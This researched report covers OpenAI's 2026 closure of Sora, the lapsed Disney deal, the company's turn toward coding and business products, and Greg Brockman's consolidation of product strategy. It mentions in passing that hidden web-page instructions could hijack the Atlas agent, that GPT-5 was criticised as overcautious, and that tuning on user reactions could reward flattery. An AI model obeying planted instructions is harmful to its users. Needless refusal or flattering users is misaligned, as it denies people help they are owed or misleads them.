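# OpenAI's 2026 product cuts: the end of Sora and the consolidation under Greg Brockman

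## OpenAI's products and the Sora app before the cuts

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos (AP, 2026). Around that date it also dropped, postponed or merged several other projects. On 15 May it told staff that Greg Brockman, its co-founder and president, would lead product strategy, and it put ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the interface for outside developers into one organisation under him. This reorganisation came seven weeks after the Sora announcement, although short accounts often date the end of Sora to it. It confirmed an existing arrangement, as Brockman had run products since early April, when the executive in charge, Fidji Simo, went on medical leave, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).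 Wired first reported the May change, and Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026) quotes its report.

### What OpenAI sells, and who runs it

ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers questions, writes, searches the web and makes images. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) reports that more than 700 million people used it each week in September 2025. A basic version is free. Individuals can pay for a Go, Plus or Pro plan, while employers and universities can buy the Business, Enterprise and Edu versions. In December 2024, Plus started at $20 a month and Pro cost $200, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024).

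Codex is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. It writes software, runs it and fixes what fails, and people increasingly use it for other office work. Programmers and their employers pay for it through a ChatGPT plan or by the amount they use. Developers pay to build OpenAI's models into their own products through the API (application programming interface). A shop's customer-service bot, for example, may run on an OpenAI model without the shopper knowing.

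OpenAI's large consumer business sets it apart from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's main competitor for sales to programmers and companies. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, expected the consumer business to make OpenAI's financial accounts look different from Anthropic's, and perhaps better.

All these products share one supply of compute, the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that OpenAI uses to train its models and then to run them, which engineers call inference. Every ChatGPT reply, Codex task and generated video uses some of it, and a chip busy with inference is not available to train the next model. Video soon used a lot of compute. In *Sora update #1*, a blog post of October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people were each generating far more clips than the company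 had expected, many of them for tiny audiences, and that it would "somehow" have to make money from them. A month earlier, in *Abundant Intelligence*, he had written that ten gigawatts of compute might find a cure for cancer or might tutor every student on earth. A company short of chips would have to choose between the two, he wrote, and he proposed building more. Neither post gives a breakdown of how OpenAI divides its chips among its products.

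In the autumn of 2025, Nick Turley headed ChatGPT and Thibault Sottiaux headed Codex. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Chief Product Officer to Lead Science Discovery Group*, Turley reported to Simo, a former chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, who had joined OpenAI in mid-August as "CEO of applications", in charge of its public-facing products. (By 2026 her title was CEO of AGI deployment, AGI being artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI exists to build.) Mark Chen, the chief research officer, ran research. Brockman worked mainly on infrastructure, the data centres and chips. Bill Peebles headed the Sora team, and Kevin Weil had just stepped down as chief product officer to start a science group.

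### The expansion of 2025

On 21 May 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy io, a start-up co-founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for almost $6.5 billion. Fortune (2025) described it as OpenAI's largest acquisition at the time and said the goal was a new generation of AI devices by 2026.

The science group followed on 2 September. Kevin Weil (2025) announced OpenAI for Science in a thread, where he called its intended product "the next great scientific instrument", a platform to speed up discovery. He planned to start with a few OpenAI researchers and a few academics who were leaders in their fields, were convinced that AI was useful and were good at explaining science. The company was also pursuing medical research.

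Then, within about three weeks, OpenAI moved into shopping, social media and web browsing. Instant Checkout, launched on 29 September, let Americans buy from Etsy sellers within a ChatGPT conversation, and OpenAI promised that more than a million merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify would soon follow. A user who asked for running shoes under $100 would see products from across the web, with a "Buy" button if the seller took part. ChatGPT passed the order to the merchant, who charged the card, shipped the goods and paid OpenAI a small fee. OpenAI said that the fee would not influence which products appeared, but when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly on whether they used Instant Checkout. At launch, customers could buy only one item at a time.

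The Sora app came out the next day. In early October OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside developers, so users could call up Spotify or the property site Zillow by name in a chat. On 21 October it released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, which at first ran only on Macs. Atlas had a sidebar for questions about the page on screen, an optional memory of sites visited and, for paying users, an agent mode that could fill a shopping basket or book an appointment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned that instructions hidden in a web page or an email might hijack the agent, and that the company's safeguards would not stop every such attack.

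Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) described this "barrage of announcements" as an apparent attempt to turn ChatGPT into a platform or operating system. Axios also expected the browser to raise OpenAI's costs further without immediately bringing in much revenue. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), writing the following March, saw less of a plan. He interpreted two app platforms, a browser, a social video app, the Ive venture, medical research and advertising as experiments in finding something more durable to sell than a model that competitors could match. His account fits the variety of products better, because an operating system needs a browser and a shop but has no obvious need for a social video app.

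### Sora from research preview to social app

Sora was a research project long before it was an app, and the name covers both. On 15 February 2024, OpenAI first showed the Sora model, which turned a written description into a video of up to a minute. The public could watch the clips, but according to OpenAI's *Sora*, the page that introduced the model, only outside specialists testing it for harms and a number of artists, designers and film-makers could use it. The page also described the model's flaws, such as showing a person biting into a cookie and leaving no bite mark.

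Sora's method helps explain both the ambitions for it and its expense. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes compressing a video and cutting it into patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short time. Patches serve the same role as tokens, the fragments of words used in a language model. During training, the model receives patches with noise added and learns to predict the clean originals. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, working on the whole clip at once. Peebles, a co-inventor of this design (the diffusion transformer), explained in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that in the traditional version every patch exchanges information with every other. This allows an object to pass behind a tree and come out looking the same. It also takes a lot of computation, because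 doubling the number of patches quadruples the number of pairs.

The researchers were interested that some of this consistency appeared without anyone programming it and improved with more training compute. They concluded that larger video models were "a promising path" towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world. Their evidence was limited, because they evaluated Sora qualitatively, through example clips. They also acknowledged in the same report that the model got the physics of shattering glass wrong.

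OpenAI made Sora generally available on 9 December 2024, in a faster version called Sora Turbo with its own website. Plus subscribers could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month at no extra charge, and Pro subscribers could make ten times as many. Each video could last up to 20 seconds. The site already had feeds of videos made by other people. OpenAI did not offer Sora in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, and it allowed only a small group of testers to make videos using real people's likenesses. OpenAI wrote in *Sora is here* (2024) that it was "still working to make the technology affordable for everyone".

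OpenAI released Sora 2 and the Sora app on 30 September 2025. The new model generated speech and sound effects in time with the picture and followed instructions across several camera shots. OpenAI emphasized its physics most. Earlier models, asked for a basketball player taking a shot, would break the laws of physics to get the ball into the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 a missed shot bounced off the backboard. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compared the original Sora to GPT-1, the company's first and barely usable language model from 2018, and said Sora 2 might be the "GPT‑3.5 moment for video". GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first ChatGPT, so the comparison implied that AI video was about to reach a mass audience.

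The app was available by invitation on iPhones in the United States and Canada. It made ten-second clips from a written prompt or a photograph without people, and anyone could "remix" another user's clip by changing the prompt. Its distinguishing feature, which OpenAI called a cameo at launch and later renamed "characters", put users into the videos. A user recorded a short video with sound, following instructions meant to prevent impersonation, and could then appear in any scene or let friends use the likeness. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that people were notified when someone used their likeness, and that they could delete the result and see even the drafts others had made. The team had not expected this feature to be the main attraction. They told Sequoia Capital that when they tested it inside the company, cameos filled the feed within days.

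That feed resembled TikTok's, but OpenAI explained how it would differ. By default it favoured people the user followed or interacted with, and videos likely to prompt the user to make something. Users could tell the recommendation system in plain language what they wanted to see. The app asked them from time to time about their wellbeing, capped how much teenagers saw in a day and let parents turn personalisation off. OpenAI wrote that it was not optimising for time spent in the feed. As an early sign that this approach worked, the team said in the podcast that nearly all users made a video on their first day, and 70 per cent of those who came back made another. These are the team's own figures from the first weeks, when invitations had brought in the keenest people.

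OpenAI hoped the app would lead to more than entertainment. Altman wrote in his launch post, *Sora 2*, that to many at the company it felt like the "ChatGPT for creativity" moment, and that he expected art to improve as it became easier to make. Peebles, from the research team, told Sequoia Capital that a good enough simulator might one day let biologists run experiments inside Sora instead of in a laboratory, though he thought this would take another leap as large as GPT-4. He also expected digital copies of people to carry out tasks and report back, and said OpenAI was releasing the app early partly to give society time to work out rules for this. Little of this required a social network. A video app could attract users and perhaps some revenue, but OpenAI did not explain how sharing ten-second clips of friends would help it build a simulator for laboratory experiments.

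The Sora app was free at launch, within limits that depended on available compute. OpenAI said its only plan for making money from it was to eventually charge for extra videos when demand was too high. AP interpreted the launch as a bid for the attention, and potentially the advertising, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. OpenAI's launch post, however, presented the usual ways of making money from social media as a source of harm to users.

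People inside and outside OpenAI had doubts about the app from the first day. Fortune (2025) reported worries that "AI slop", a flood of synthetic clips, would crowd out human work, and quoted the political scientist Jose Marichal on the appeal of implausible scenes that looked real. Altman also feared a feed that trained itself to be addictive. His test for the app was whether most users, looking back over six months, would feel that it had made their lives better. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would discontinue the service. He did not say how OpenAI would measure this, though the app already asked users about their mood and wellbeing occasionally.

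Copyright caused problems sooner. OpenAI had asked people's permission before using their faces, but owners of films, games and cartoons had to request removal. Within days of the launch, Altman promised these owners controls closer to the opt-in rule for faces, including the option to block all use of their characters, and a share of the revenue those characters generated. Neither arrangement suited dead celebrities, who could not consent and were not copyrighted characters. Users put Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers into outlandish scenes, and AP reports that OpenAI cracked down only after family estates and an actors' union protested.

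## December 2025 to mid-March 2026: from "code red" to "side quests"

On Monday, 1 December 2025, two months after the Sora app launched, Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in a memo to OpenAI's staff. The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported the memo's contents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said Altman wanted a "surge" of work on the chatbot.

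The immediate cause was Google, which two weeks earlier had released Gemini 3, the newest version of the model behind its Gemini chatbot, and had put it into Google Search on the first day. The model beat OpenAI's on several benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reported that Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October, while OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. The gap was wider than the difference between these numbers, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the chatbot every week. Still, Altman had warned staff in an earlier memo to expect "rough vibes" from Google's revival. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years before.

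OpenAI also faced complaints from its users. The company grades internal emergencies from yellow through orange to red, and it had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Critics found GPT-5, released in August 2025, cold, overcautious and less helpful with simple tasks. An update in November made it warmer.

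In the memo, Altman asked for better personalisation, speed, reliability and image generation, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). Google's image generator, Nano Banana, had been drawing users away. To free people for this work, he delayed advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, the Associated Press (2025) reported. He wrote that OpenAI would postpone these projects rather than scrap them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Altman was delaying advertising income to protect the audience that advertisers would later pay to reach. OpenAI needed that income, because most people used ChatGPT free of charge and the company forecast internally that it would need about $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to make a profit.

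A week later the Journal published more of the memo, which Tangermann summarised in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. Altman wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people pick the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. He also called for "better use of user signals", which meant relying more on users' reactions to improve the model. Tangermann objected that this could reward flattery, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. The Journal also reported that OpenAI might pause Sora. *OpenAI's 'code red' exposes internal rift over ChatGPT's future*, by Chang and Hsiao, described an eight-week halt to projects including Sora and advertising. OpenAI did not close the Sora app at that point, ten weeks after its launch.

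On 9 December, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, publicly called the code red "a way of forcing company focus" and "quite refreshing" for a company "doing a bazillion things" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). He said many businesses do this from time to time and that OpenAI would come out of it.

OpenAI did so quickly, but its list of products did not get shorter. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* noted in March that launches had continued at much the same pace since December. By then OpenAI had put advertisements into the free version of ChatGPT and was still planning an "adult mode" for sexual content. Altman had used the code red to change what staff worked on first, not to decide which products OpenAI should stop making.

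### The worry shifts from Google to Anthropic

Gemini threatened OpenAI's position with the general public, while Anthropic threatened its sales to programmers and companies. Anthropic's best-known product was Claude Code, a coding agent like Codex. In the week after the code red, Nolan was already describing Anthropic as a favourite of businesses, and of software engineers in particular. At the same event, Lightcap acknowledged that OpenAI had ChatGPT for individual workers and the API for developers but little in between, such as an assistant that an employee could direct and that also worked deep inside the employer's systems.

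In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which offered agents of this kind to people who did not write software. OpenAI answered on 2 February with a Codex desktop app, which Fortune (2026) described as easier to use than earlier versions and said might also appeal to people who were not software engineers. Within days OpenAI released a stronger coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex. Later that month it hired Peter Steinberger, who created the popular agent platform OpenClaw. In early March it released GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model designed to work across several programs on a computer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only*.

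OpenAI counted 1.6 million Codex users on 4 March (Kahn, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, 2026). Within about two weeks, Simo put the figure at more than two million a week, nearly four times the level at the start of the year. Claude Code still earned more, with annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of over $2.5 billion, compared with just over $1 billion for Codex in early 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pivots to coding and enterprise as market share declines* (2026).

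### What the market figures measured

Four firms supplied most of the market data in this debate, and each measured something different. Similarweb, which sells data on web traffic, counts visits to chatbot websites. Apptopia sells similar data on mobile apps. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates how much companies spend on AI models. Ramp, a start-up that helps companies manage expenses, counts how many of its customers pay each AI supplier.

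The Similarweb twelve-month comparison that reporters quoted most often comes from its January 2026 tracker. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* still used it in mid-May, although ChatGPT's share had fallen further by then, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). The Apptopia figures appeared in Fortune (2026), and the spending estimates appeared in Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Ramp's April figures come from its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and the comparison with a year earlier comes from VentureBeat.

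| Producer | Measure | Period | OpenAI | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb, quoted by The Next Web | Visits to chatbot websites | Twelve months to January 2026 | 86.7% to 64.5% | Gemini 5.7% to 21.5% |
| Similarweb | Visits to AI websites worldwide | June 2025 to May 2026 | About 76% to 53% | Gemini under 9% to 27–28%; Claude about 2% to 9% |
| Apptopia, quoted by Fortune | Share of the chatbot app market | January 2025 to January 2026 | 69.1% to 45.3% | Gemini 14.7% to 25.2%; Grok 1.6% to 15.2% |
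| Menlo Ventures | Companies' spending on models through APIs | 2023 to 2025 | 50% to 27% | Anthropic 12% to 40%; Google 7% to 21% |
| Ramp | Share of Ramp's business customers that pay | April 2025 to April 2026 | About 32% to 32.3% | Anthropic under 8% to 34.4% |

ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 76 to 53 per cent over the year to May 2026, but Similarweb found that its number of visits stayed roughly flat while visits to competing sites grew. If ChatGPT's visits did not change, total visits to all the sites must have risen by about 43 per cent. The dip was sharper around the new year, when Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data* reported a 22 per cent fall in OpenAI's visits over twelve weeks, while Gemini's rose by 49 per cent. Those weeks included Christmas, but a holiday lull would not explain Gemini's growth. Website visits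 also exclude the mobile apps, and ChatGPT's American app audience was still growing. Similarweb has a commercial interest in a fragmented market because it sells a service that tracks how brands appear across several AI platforms, and its article recommends that service.

Menlo Ventures has a more direct interest because it is an investor in Anthropic, as it discloses. Its estimate rests on a survey of 495 American decision-makers, which an outside research firm helped conduct in November 2025. Respondents reported what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each application and checked the results against public financial figures where it could. The estimate covers only models that companies reach through an API, though Tech Newsday described it in March as Anthropic's share of "the enterprise AI market". Menlo thinks companies spent $12.5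 billion on these models in 2025, out of $37 billion on generative AI as a whole. It counts subscriptions such as ChatGPT Enterprise in a separate category and names OpenAI's product among the leaders there. In coding, Menlo estimated Anthropic's share at 54 per cent and OpenAI's at 21 per cent.

Ramp's data come from card and invoice payments, so they do not depend on what managers remember. But they cover only Ramp's customers, and a company that pays for one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. When earlier monthly figures were unfavorable to OpenAI, the company replied that Ramp's sample was too small, and compared the exercise to judging the world lemon market from a child's lemonade stand. Evans, who relayed the remark, had also questioned the sample size. But small samples usually produce erratic results, and Ramp's moved steadily in one direction. Anthropic was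 11 percentage points behind OpenAI in February 2026 and 4.6 points behind in March, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, and 2.1 points ahead in April. A more serious possibility is that Ramp's customers are not typical of companies in general. In March, Anthropic led among firms with venture capital funding and in software, finance and professional services, while OpenAI led in every other sector.

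OpenAI had not lost many customers over the year either. Its share of Ramp's businesses was almost the same in April 2026 as twelve months before, while Anthropic's had more than quadrupled. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52 per cent of the businesses that used either supplier paid for both. But OpenAI was missing out on most of the growth, and its share had started to fall during the winter. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* recorded a fall of 1.5 points for OpenAI in February, the largest one-month drop for any AI company since the index began.

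### Simo's speech

In the second week of March, Simo told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI would concentrate on coding and business customers. The Wall Street Journal and The Information reported her remarks on 16 March. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, in remarks seen by the Journal. She said OpenAI had to "nail productivity", above all for businesses, and called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". According to Quartz, she also said OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red". Altman had declared a "code red" in December to speed up work on a consumer chatbot in response to Google.

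CNBC obtained a partial transcript. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications* quotes Simo's plan to turn ChatGPT's users into heavy users of compute by "transforming ChatGPT into a productivity tool". OpenAI was short of chips, but people who gave ChatGPT long pieces of office work might pay for the compute they used, whereas Sora's users had been making large numbers of videos largely for free. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users at the end of February, including over 50 million paying consumer subscribers. It also had more than 9 million business users. An unnamed source told CNBC that the company might go public by the fourth quarter, which gave it another reason to look for steady revenue.

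Simo did not announce which projects OpenAI would cut. Altman and Chen were reviewing what the company could give less priority, and staff would hear the results within weeks. The Information noted that OpenAI had already retreated from selling goods directly inside ChatGPT, and that Altman had quickly denied rumours that it might close its hardware business.

Current and former employees, whom the Journal did not name, told the newspaper why they thought OpenAI's earlier approach had failed. Altman had compared that approach to "betting on a series of startups" inside the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026). The employees said that the strategy was hard to follow, that compute moved between teams at short notice, and that the Sora team sat in the research department although it ran one of the company's most prominent consumer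 products. Simo made a similar complaint in an internal note that week. She wrote that OpenAI had spread itself "across too many apps and stacks", which had slowed it down and hurt quality, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI plans desktop 'super app'*. She proposed a desktop "super app" that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas. Brockman would temporarily oversee the work.

### Focus or experiment

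Evans thought OpenAI might be cutting back on the wrong thing. If the side projects were experiments, as he believed, focusing did not give OpenAI the lasting advantage it had been looking for. In February, he had argued in *How will OpenAI compete?* that about half a dozen organisations had models of roughly equal ability and overtook one another every few weeks. OpenAI had far more users than most of them, but only 5 per cent paid, and 80 per cent had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day. ChatGPT also lacked the network effect that makes a social network more useful to each person as others join. Without such an advantage, Evans wrote, a company can only try to execute better than everyone else every day, which he did not consider a strategy.

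On this view, a social video app or a browser was worth trying even if it would probably fail, because one success might hold users in a way that a chatbot could not. But some of the launches seemed to Evans like the result of hiring many ambitious people very quickly, and he thought that in some OpenAI had copied the form of successful platforms without understanding why they had worked.

"Companies go through phases of exploration and phases of refocus; both are critical," Simo wrote on X on 19 March, in a post that TechSpot reproduced. She thought that when a new bet started to work, as Codex had, a company should put more into it and avoid distractions. Her argument implies that the experiments had a purpose and that Codex was the one that succeeded. The Sora app, by comparison, had reached the top of Apple's App Store and then failed to hold its audience. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's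 agent mode lost most of its users because people did not know what it was for.

Limited compute is a stronger argument for focus. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) pointed out that social media companies can expand cheaply, whereas an AI company needs expensive infrastructure and cannot do everything at once. Brockman said on a podcast that spring that OpenAI did not have enough compute "for even a personal assistant and the Codex line". Staff were apparently less scarce, since Evans relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. If chips were the main constraint, the case for cutting a project depended on how much compute it used. That case was strong for video generation and much weaker for a browser or a checkout button, though these still took up managers' attention.

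Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner told Tech Brew that business customers bring larger and more predictable revenue, and that the return on coding tools is easier to see. Anthropic was the obvious example of a company with a narrow focus, as it had stayed out of image, audio and video generation. Google had many products and was still gaining on ChatGPT, but it could fund them with profits from an established business, and OpenAI had no such profits.

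The timing of Anthropic's rise gives less support to Simo's idea that side quests had let Anthropic get ahead. Menlo dates Anthropic's lead in coding models to June 2024, more than a year before the Sora app, Atlas or Instant Checkout launched, and Anthropic's share of spending had already doubled between 2023 and 2024. Menlo's survey took place only weeks after OpenAI's busiest run of launches. The distractions of late 2025 may have slowed OpenAI's response, but they cannot have caused most of the loss the survey measured.

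It was not clear that customers for coding tools would stay either. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, cautioned in May that Anthropic's lead was not secure, because Codex did the same tasks more cheaply and customers could switch very easily. OpenAI could therefore win programmers back quickly, but it was moving its resources into a market where it could lose them again just as fast.

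## 24 March 2026: OpenAI ends Sora

Altman and Chen's review produced its first large result on Tuesday, 24 March 2026, eight days after the press reported Simo's speech. Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI would start winding down its video products, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The A.V. Club's *OpenAI’s Sora is headed to that great data center in the sky*. Unnamed sources told Reuters, in a report carried by CGTN (2026), that executives had been debating Sora's future for some time. However, some members of the Sora team heard of the decision only that morning and were surprised.

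The day before, OpenAI had published a 750-word guide called "Creating with Sora safely". Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* took this as a sign that the company had decided in a hurry. But the guide's writers may not have known what the executives were discussing.

The public found out that afternoon from a post by the Sora account on X. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes the original opening, "We're saying goodbye to Sora." The team thanked everyone who had made and shared videos, acknowledged that the news was disappointing, and promised to announce closing dates and ways to save work. OpenAI later edited the first line. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), published that night, quotes the company as "saying goodbye to the Sora app". In The Verge's *Why OpenAI killed Sora*,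 Field (2026) suggested that OpenAI may have changed the wording to leave room for more research with the model behind the app. The new wording was clearer about the research but understated the closure, because OpenAI was ending more than the app.

OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood told reporters that the company had decided to discontinue Sora "in the consumer app and API". She said that "as we focus and compute demand grows", the Sora research team would continue to work on simulating the world to advance robotics. Focus and compute demand were the only reasons she gave, though her wording linked them to the team's future work and not to the closure. She did not mention Sora's losses, its shrinking audience or the complaints about it.

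### What closed, and when

Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* that OpenAI was discontinuing the iPhone app, the Sora website and the API for the video model. In a separate analysis, Axios reported that OpenAI also said it would not support video generation in ChatGPT. Earlier in March the company had reportedly planned to add Sora's video generation to the chatbot, just as it intended to fold Codex and Atlas into the super app. OpenAI dropped that plan too, and so stopped offering AI video altogether.

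OpenAI said in a help page, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, that the app and website would close on 26 April and the API on 24 September. Developers presumably needed the extra time to move their products to another company's model.

OpenAI urged users to download their work before the closing dates. They could request a copy of the videos and images in their Sora library and would get an email when it was ready. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* reported that the company had not decided whether to offer a final export period afterwards, but would email users if it did. It would then permanently delete their Sora data. The help page still gave instructions for exporting after the app had closed, so 26 April was not an absolute deadline, though OpenAI advised people to export as soon as possible. Customers who had bought video credits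 could spend them on Codex or request a refund through the usual process for ChatGPT subscriptions.

OpenAI continued the research but moved the Sora team to "world models", systems that learn how objects move and affect one another, with the long-term goal of "automating the physical economy". This was close to what the researchers had set out to do in 2024. OpenAI had added the social network later and could drop it without giving up the original project.

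### The Disney agreement

The closure also ended a partnership that OpenAI and the Walt Disney Company had announced in December 2025 and that was to last three years. Disney would license more than 200 characters, including some from Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, for people to use in Sora videos, and its streaming service, Disney+, would show a selection of the videos. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to buy more shares, and become a "major customer", using OpenAI's technology to build new products and giving its employees ChatGPT.

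The Disney licence offered OpenAI a lawful supply of famous characters after the copyright dispute of the Sora app's first weeks, and it might bring back users who had lost interest. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Jin and Toonkel (2026), reports that for Disney the deal was evidence that it could earn money by licensing its characters to AI companies. The day before the companies announced the deal, Disney had sent Google a letter demanding that it stop what Disney called copyright infringement "on a massive scale".

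The deal was not final. In December OpenAI said it depended on further negotiation, approval by both companies' boards and the usual closing conditions, as *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans* pointed out. The companies began to work together anyway. In February Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, told investors that short Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+, which was preparing a feed of vertical clips. OpenAI started testing a version of Sora for businesses, which Disney expected to introduce as early as the spring. Selected executives would have used it for work ranging from marketing campaigns to special effects, and OpenAI would not have had access to what they made.

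On the evening of Monday, 23 March, teams from OpenAI and Disney met to work on a project linked to Sora. Thirty minutes after the meeting, Disney's team learned that OpenAI was dropping the product, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, calling it "a big rug-pull". But Jin and Toonkel reported that many Disney executives found out less than an hour before Tuesday's announcement. Both accounts could be true if the people at the meeting heard on Monday evening and other executives heard the next day. In that case, Disney's team knew before some of OpenAI's own Sora staff did. Fortune (2026) also reported the 30-minute figure but took it from Reuters, so its article is not independent confirmation.

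Altman later said on the podcast *Mostly Human* that he had personally called Josh D'Amaro, who had just succeeded Iger. Ace's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Felt ‘Terrible’ Telling Josh D’Amaro About Sora Shutdown* quotes Altman as saying that D'Amaro's first words were "I get it", and that disappointing a partner was "super sad". In a similarly mild public statement, Disney said that it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business" and would keep looking for AI platforms that respected creators' rights.

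Reports differed on which company ended the agreement. Axios' source said OpenAI was winding down its work with Disney. The Hollywood Reporter, quoted by Engadget, said Disney was leaving the deal, and The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* reported that the shutdown had prompted Disney to abandon its investment. These accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since the licence had little purpose without Sora. Two people told Reuters that the transaction had never closed and that Disney had paid nothing, and Axios' source also said that no money had changed hands.

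OpenAI did not urgently need the $1 billion. On the same day, it announced that it was raising another $10 billion from investors, which brought its latest funding round to more than $120 billion. But it also lost a prospective large customer in a spring when it was trying to sell more to big companies, and it had just shown Disney how abruptly it could withdraw a product. Jin and Toonkel reported at the end of March that the relationship was "effectively dormant" and that Disney was discussing other AI tools with more than a dozen companies.

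Disney may have lost less. Laura Martin, an analyst at the investment bank Needham & Co., said in TheWrap's *RIP Sora* that the end of the deal would reduce friction with performers and writers while Disney was negotiating with their unions. Dave Davis of Protege, a company that licenses film and sound to AI developers, told Field that Disney was clearly still open to similar agreements. Davis's business depends on such agreements, but Disney's statement supports his claim.

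### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI expanded on its first explanation over the following days. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company was "ruthlessly" giving its compute to whatever produced the most long-term economic value, so it could serve businesses and developers more efficiently. In a note to employees, Altman praised their willingness to make "difficult trade-offs". Field reported that OpenAI also wanted its existing compute for agents. All of these statements describe a choice between uses for scarce chips, but none includes the number Sora used.

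Jin and Toonkel, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI was weeks from finishing a model code-named Spud and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Altman told staff on 24 March that the initial development of Spud was complete. OpenAI therefore wanted the chips largely for inference, which is also what the Sora app used them for. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that summarizes the Journal's reporting, says OpenAI had moved Sora's chips to Spud before announcing the closure. Jin and Toonkel wrote only that OpenAI needed to free up chips, and did not say when the transfer took place.

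Some employees had long thought that Sora received too much computing power. OpenAI's researchers can see on an internal dashboard how the company divides its chips among groups, and the Sora team's share surprised some of them. Video earned little, and the work did not improve the language models behind most of OpenAI's other products. The Information reported that employees had complained about how much compute Sora used, and one of Reuters' sources said that it left other teams with less. The resentment may have been worse because the Sora team belonged to a world simulation group, separate from the main research team, and kept its work so secret that former employees called it a start-up within a start-up.

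The Journal's account also suggests why OpenAI had favoured the project for so long. In spring 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was offering OpenAI's researchers very large salaries to move, and Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, briefly considered leaving. OpenAI gave him a raise, and he soon had wider responsibilities, including a new video model and the app. Jin and Toonkel do not establish that OpenAI expanded Sora to keep him, though the sequence makes it plausible. Altman also wanted OpenAI to reshape popular culture and entertainment.

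OpenAI seems to have left video completely because of the cost of training a new model. It had originally planned to keep selling video through ChatGPT even as it retreated from Sora, and the Sora team was about to start training a model for this. Video models cost far more to create than language models because they have to learn how whole moving scenes behave, and OpenAI cancelled the training after calculating the cost. Closing the Sora app would free the chips its users were occupying, but a video feature in ChatGPT would have required the new model and offered it to a much larger audience.

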